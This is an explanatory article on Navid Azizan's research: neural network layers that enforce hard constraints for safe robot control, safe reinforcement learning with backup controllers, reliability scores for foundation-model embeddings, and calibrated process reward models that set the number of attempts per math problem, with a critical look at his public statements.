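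The layer is active during training, so the network learns to give outputs that are good after correction. In one test, Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested them between −2 and 2, with certain regions off limits. HardNet had a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with 1.85 for a plain network and 1.15 for DC3, an earlier method that corrects outputs in many small steps. Part of this advantage came from the constraints, which gave HardNet some information about the range where it had no data.

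In another test, the networks had to solve optimization problems with 100 variables and 100 constraints. HardNet's solutions met every constraint and were about 1% worse than a conventional solver's. After 22 minutes of training, HardNet took 7 milliseconds, compared with 1,182 for the solver.

The test closest to Azizan's control work was a simulated wheeled robot steering around two obstacles. Min and Azizan used control barrier functions, which limit the robot's command at each moment to keep it in a safe region. A barrier function h is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge, and the command must keep h from falling faster than a set multiple of h. The robot therefore has to approach the edge more slowly as it gets closer, as in the wall example.

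| Method | Cost of the path | Largest accumulated violation |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional safety filter | 948 | 0 |
| Plain network | 422 | 157.6 |
| Network trained with penalties | 480 | 6.9 |
| DC3 | 480 | 6.9 |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 |

The conventional filter takes a controller designed without accounting for the obstacles and changes each command as little as possible. HardNet's paths had a 45% lower cost than the filter's because its network could plan around the obstacles. Their cost was 8% higher than that of the penalty-trained network's paths, but that network broke the rules.

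Later papers extended the kinds of constraints a layer can enforce. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from outside Azizan's lab, removed the cap on the number of linear constraints. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026), from his lab, handled curved constraints, such as staying outside an ellipse. Its layer approximates each constraint with a straight one near the current output, makes a cautious HardNet correction and repeats. The researchers proved that the violations shrink toward zero if the constraints are smooth and don't become redundant where the output violates them.

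In a test of HardNet++, a network planned ten steps for a wheeled robot from each of 100 starting points, with 500 corrections per plan. Its plans were on average 1.4% worse than a solver's, compared with 13.6% for DC3. They still violated the constraints slightly, by up to 0.006 for the obstacle and 0.058 for the robot's equations of motion, while DC3 satisfied the equations of motion exactly. HardNet++ covers many more problems than HardNet but, unlike HardNet, does not satisfy the constraints exactly.

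### Wrong models and missing constraints

HardNet guarantees that a command meets the constraint an engineer wrote, but the machine's safety also depends on the accuracy of the model behind that constraint. Suppose the robot approaching the wall is on a slope that adds 0.5 meters per second to its speed, and its engineer left the slope out of the model. If the network always commands the highest speed allowed, the robot hits the wall after 1.6 seconds, even though every command satisfied the constraint.

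A missing constraint is just as serious. If a second wall has no barrier function, HardNet does nothing to keep the robot away from it. The control test avoided both problems because Min and Azizan assumed they knew the robot's dynamics and had a barrier function for each obstacle.

A constraint can also be impossible to meet. A robot moving at 3 meters per second that can slow by only 1 meter per second each second needs 4.5 meters to stop. If it is heading toward a wall 2 meters away, no command is safe and HardNet's first assumption fails. The controller has to act before the robot reaches such a state.

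In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yun, Li and Azizan first trained a backup controller using reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. The backup earns a larger reward the sooner it brings the machine safely to a small region where a simple controller can provably hold it. A second network then learns the actual task. Before each command, the system simulates the backup from the current state and works out which commands would keep a safe recovery available. A layer based on HardNet then selects the allowed command closest to the network's output. The guarantee covers only states from which the simulated recovery succeeds, so it doesn't require a proof that the backup works everywhere.

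They tested the method on a simulated drone that had to follow a vertical loop peaking at 3.5 meters while staying below a 3-meter ceiling. The drone stayed below the ceiling in all 10,000 test flights. Its typical position error was 0.59 meters, compared with 1.34 meters for a hand-designed backup. A controller trained only with heavy penalties was safe in 99.9% of flights and never exceeded the ceiling by more than 4 millimeters, but its error was 1.14 meters. In this test, the method's main advantage was combining safety with accurate flying.

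When Yun and colleagues removed the layer after training, none of the flights were safe. Adding it only after training made every flight safe, but tracking was 41–45% worse than when the network had trained with it.

The guarantee still requires a known model of the machine or an accurate simulator, and the machine must start in a state from which the backup can recover. Yun and colleagues argue that formal guarantees are "generally impossible" without prior knowledge of the dynamics. They left uncertain dynamics, constraints based on camera images, and hardware tests to future work.

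Other researchers are trying to rely less on an exact model. *Neural Barriers* (2026) proposes a controller that learns the model's error as it runs, estimates how uncertain that correction is and tightens its safety constraints to match. Its safety guarantee holds with a chosen probability. Azizan's CAREER project similarly aims for safe reinforcement learning that adjusts online instead of always planning for the worst case.

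## How does he propose to tell when an AI model may be wrong, and what has he said about AI safety?

Azizan's control methods can guarantee safety only where an engineer can define a safe command. Nobody can write such a rule for a correct image label or a correct line of a mathematical argument, so for AI models that produce these, his lab tries to estimate how likely the model is to be wrong on a particular input. Young-Jin Park, an MIT graduate student in LIDS, led two papers on this with Azizan as senior author. The first, from 2024, covers the internal representations of image models, and the second, from 2025, covers the scores that guide language models through mathematical problems.

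### Comparing representations through their neighbors

A foundation model is a large model trained on general data and later adapted to many tasks. Given an image, it may output only a vector (a list of numbers), called a representation, rather than a label. Users then train a small classifier on these vectors for their own task, such as telling foxes from dogs. If the vector for an image is poor, every classifier that uses it may get that image wrong, even with more training data.

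Deep Ensembles and similar methods treat a prediction as doubtful when several models give different answers. Park, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Representation Reliability in Self-Supervised Learning Models*, showed why this fails for vectors. Suppose a second model's space is the first's rotated by 90 degrees, so that the first model puts a fox image at (1, 0) and the second puts it at (0, 1). Classifiers trained on the two models can still give identical answers for every image. The researchers proved that vectors can be arbitrarily far apart while all the predictions built on them agree. Matching vectors can also mislead, because both models might put the fox at (1, 0), where the first model puts dogs and the second puts cats.

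Rotating a space does not change which points lie close together, so the method compares neighbors. It takes 5,000 reference images from the training data and finds the 100 nearest to the test image in each model's space. For each pair of models, it divides the number of images on both lists by the number on at least one list. If two lists share 60 images, they contain 140 different images in total, so their overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. The final score combines the overlaps of all the pairs, and a high score means that the models place the test image near many of the same reference images.

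A theorem supports this. If some reference image lies within a distance ε of the test image in every model's space, the standard deviation of the models' predictions for the test image is at most

√2 × L × ε + σ

Here L caps how sharply the classifiers' outputs can change between nearby points, and σ is the standard deviation of the predictions for the reference image. With L = 1, ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.19. Nobody can know σ before choosing a task, so the method counts many shared neighbors because at least one may be reliable.

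The theorem is about whether models agree, and models trained in the same way on the same data can agree on a wrong answer. MIT News' *How to assess a general-purpose AI model's reliability before it's deployed* therefore overstated the result by reporting that consistent representations mean the model is reliable.

Park and colleagues trained ten copies of each image network from different random starts, using three training methods, two network sizes and two datasets. They then trained a simple classifier for every pair of classes and checked whether images with higher scores had smaller prediction errors. They measured these errors with the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. The neighbor score beat four simpler measures in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Its correlations with the errors imply that, given two random images, it picked the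 more reliable one about 59% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

It did worse when the classifiers worked on a different dataset from the one used to train the networks, which is closer to how people use foundation models. In that setting it was right for only 51% to 58% of pairs, and the vector's length alone was a better guide in 7 of 18 comparisons. Its main advantage was that it correlated positively with reliability in every setting, while each of the other measures sometimes correlated negatively. The results support using it as a weak warning sign, but not as the only test a hospital or carmaker relies on.

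Park and colleagues also used the score to choose among the three training methods for each image. The score did well, but on the smaller network the raw disagreement between vectors did better, even though their theorem shows that raw disagreement can fail. They suggest that the error in raw disagreement is about the same size for networks of the same design and so cancels out in a ranking.

Training ten models is expensive. The researchers found that two were generally enough to beat the simpler measures, but even one extra copy of a large commercial model would cost far more than most users could pay. A later version of the paper, retitled *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, avoids this by adding small random changes to one model's parameters to make ten variants. The method uses whichever size of change spreads the scores out most. On the original datasets, it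 was right for about 56% to 66% of pairs.

When MIT News quoted Marco Pavone as an outside expert in 2024, he called the original method "a promising step" and hoped for an extension of this kind that would not need several models. Pavone was not involved in the paper, but he had been Azizan's postdoctoral host and had written the 2021 paper on unfamiliar inputs with him, so he was not a disinterested judge of the work.

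### How many attempts a problem needs

Language models often do better on hard mathematical problems when they make several attempts. A process reward model (PRM), which scores the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning, can then choose the best attempt. In the simplest version, called best-of-N, the language model writes N complete solutions and the PRM picks the one with the highest score. Most systems use the same N for every problem, which wastes computation on easy problems and may allow too few attempts on hard ones.

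Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, set N separately for each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. To get at least one correct solution with probability C, the system therefore needs

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. For C = 0.99, a problem with p = 0.5 needs 7 attempts and one with p = 0.1 needs 44.

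PRM scores run from 0 to 1, and people often read them as the probability p. If the PRM gives 0.5 when the true value is 0.1, the system makes 7 attempts instead of 44, and its chance of getting at least one correct solution falls from 99% to about 52%. Choosing N, the number of attempts, therefore requires calibration, meaning that predicted events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. The same error need not affect the choice of the best solution, which depends only on the order of the scores.

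The PRMs they tested were badly overconfident, especially with weak language models and hard problems. Some of the errors were close to 1, meaning the PRM rated a solution as almost certain to succeed when the language model almost always failed from that point. On the project's website, Park and colleagues blame the training process. Developers often train a PRM on solutions from one strong model, so its scores reflect that model's chance of finishing correctly. The PRM then gives a weaker model the same score at the same step.

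To correct this, the researchers took 500 problems from a standard training set and had each language model write eight solutions to each. From each step of every solution, the same model wrote eight continuations. The researchers used the share that reached the right answer as an estimate of p. If a solution has ten steps on average, this takes 320,000 continuations for each language model. They then retrained a small part of the PRM to predict these shares.

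They trained the PRM to predict three quantiles of p, at 10%, 50% and 90%, rather than its average, and used the 10% quantile to set N. The true p should be below this value only about one time in ten. Suppose that among steps that look alike to the PRM, half have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1. The 10% quantile is 0.1, so the system makes 44 attempts at each problem. With the average, 0.5, it would make only 7, far too few for the hard half. To get the 10% quantile, the training penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size.

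They also proved that the method succeeds with probability at least C × (1 − b), where b is at least as large as the quantile used. With C = 0.99 and the 10% quantile, the guaranteed probability is at most 89%. The proof assumes that the PRM always identifies a correct solution, that N has no upper limit, and that new problems resemble those used for calibration.

### Gains and losses

The researchers tested six open language models from 2024 and early 2025, with 1 to 8 billion parameters and much weaker than today's leading models. One test was MATH500, a set of 500 problems similar to those used for calibration. The other used 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder American school competition. Calibration reduced the Brier score, here the average squared gap between predicted and observed success rates, for every model on both tests. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, it fell from 0.41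 to 0.07. On another measure of calibration, two of the six models got slightly worse on MATH500.

The table shows accuracy with a single attempt, with 64 attempts at every problem, and with the adaptive method, which could use at most 64.

| Test and model | One attempt | Always 64 | Adaptive | Share of the 64 attempts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% | 64% |
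| MATH500, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 83.7% | 23% |
| MATH500, R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 85.7% | 31% |
| AIME, Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.9% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 91% |
| AIME, R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1% | 26.7% | 18.0% | 96% |

On MATH500, the method lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points, depending on the model, and used 36% to 77% fewer attempts. Without calibration, the same rule led to about one attempt per problem, so accuracy was no better than with a single attempt. This is the paper's clearest evidence that overconfidence does practical harm.

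On AIME the method saved almost no attempts, because it rated nearly every problem as hard. Accuracy rose for three models and fell for the other three. The largest drop, for R1-Qwen-7B, amounts to about five problems at 1.7 points each. Part of that drop is probably chance, because both methods used nearly the same number of attempts and the same PRM to choose the answer.

The researchers also tried beam search, in which the language model extends several partial solutions one step at a time and the PRM's scores determine which to keep. The adaptive method can change either how many partial solutions are kept or how many ways the model extends each one. When it changed the number of extensions, R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy on AIME rose from 13.3% to 31.7% with 45% of the computation, while Qwen-2.5-7B's fell from 21.7% to 18.3% with 74% of the computation.

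Park and colleagues write that the method cuts the computation for beam search by "up to about 75%", while MIT News' *A smarter way for large language models to think about hard problems* reported that it used "as little as one-half" of the computation of existing methods. The 75% figure is the best beam search result, from Llama-3.1-8B on AIME. The model solved four of the 60 problems instead of two, so this result is weak evidence that the method maintains accuracy. One-half is closer to a typical result. On MATH500, the version that changes how many partial solutions it keeps used 53% of the usual computation, averaged over the six models.

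### Other work on the problem in 2026

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who work outside Azizan's lab, have since found the same overconfidence on problems that combine images and text, in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*. They split a PRM's error into two parts. For example, a PRM might give 0.8 to a step from which the strong model that produced its training data succeeds 70% of the time, while the weaker model now in use succeeds 30% of the time. Of the total error of 0.5, 0.1 comes from the PRM's imperfect training and 0.4 from the change of model.

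Their own PRM combines 20 predictions for each step, giving more weight to low predictions and to those likely to be reliable. It clearly improved calibration, cutting the average Brier score from 0.209 to 0.173. When it chose among 16 solutions, average accuracy rose only slightly, from 55.0% to 56.5%. With the adaptive rule from Azizan's lab, accuracy was 56.1%.

Two other papers from 2026 change what the PRM predicts. Quantile regression, the 2025 method, gives only the quantiles chosen before training and can produce impossible results, such as a 50% quantile below the 10% quantile. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) learn all the quantiles at once and keep them in order. Their method reduced the Brier score by 44% on MATH500 and 66% on AIME, compared with 25% and 47% for quantile regression. This does not prove that it beats the 2025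 method, because they adapted that method for their comparison and trained only a new output layer. The paper is also not fully independent, since Greenewald was an author of the 2025 paper and Ma and colleagues thank Azizan for conversations. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a PRM that outputs a second number showing how far to trust its score.

A general-purpose judge may eventually do this job better than a specialized PRM. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that a model trained to give calibrated answers was better at finding wrong steps than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the main PRM in the 2025 paper. The calibrated model's average F1, a score that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, was 5 points higher. The 2026 paper also found overconfidence in another kind of reward model, trained on people's preferences between answers, which predicted a 90%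 chance of success where the true rate was 47%.

### His public statements

Azizan's two main public statements on reliable AI come from the university's news stories about these papers. In 2024 he explained to MIT News why foundation models need a measure of reliability. He said that any model can make mistakes, but that "models that know when they are wrong are more useful", a variation on the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. He added that foundation models' abstract representations make such a measure harder to build.

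In 2025, as his group presented the PRM paper at the NeurIPS conference, he described the cost of running AI models as a major bottleneck for companies building the most advanced ones. He told MIT News that models that can "know what they don't know" can spend more computation on hard problems and less on easy ones, which "makes reasoning both more reliable and far more efficient". He also cited OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.1 as evidence that adaptive reasoning works. The release shows that OpenAI was pursuing a similar idea, but not that it used his group's method.

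The paper supports his claim about efficiency better than his claim about reliability. Compared with always making 64 attempts, the adaptive method was slightly less accurate for every model on MATH500, and its results on AIME were mixed. It was much more reliable than the same method with an uncalibrated PRM, which may be the comparison he had in mind. "Know" is also a loose description, because a separate PRM makes the estimate and has to learn how often each language model fails. The system also gives the hardest problems the most attempts instead of reporting that it can't solve them, although Park and colleagues write that it could answer "I don't know" or pass the problem to a stronger model. They list safety monitoring as another use for calibrated scores, but their experiments are about saving computation.

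Both statements are about AI models that make mistakes without warning. Azizan does not discuss regulation, catastrophic risk or alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) in either statement, so they do not show his position on these topics.
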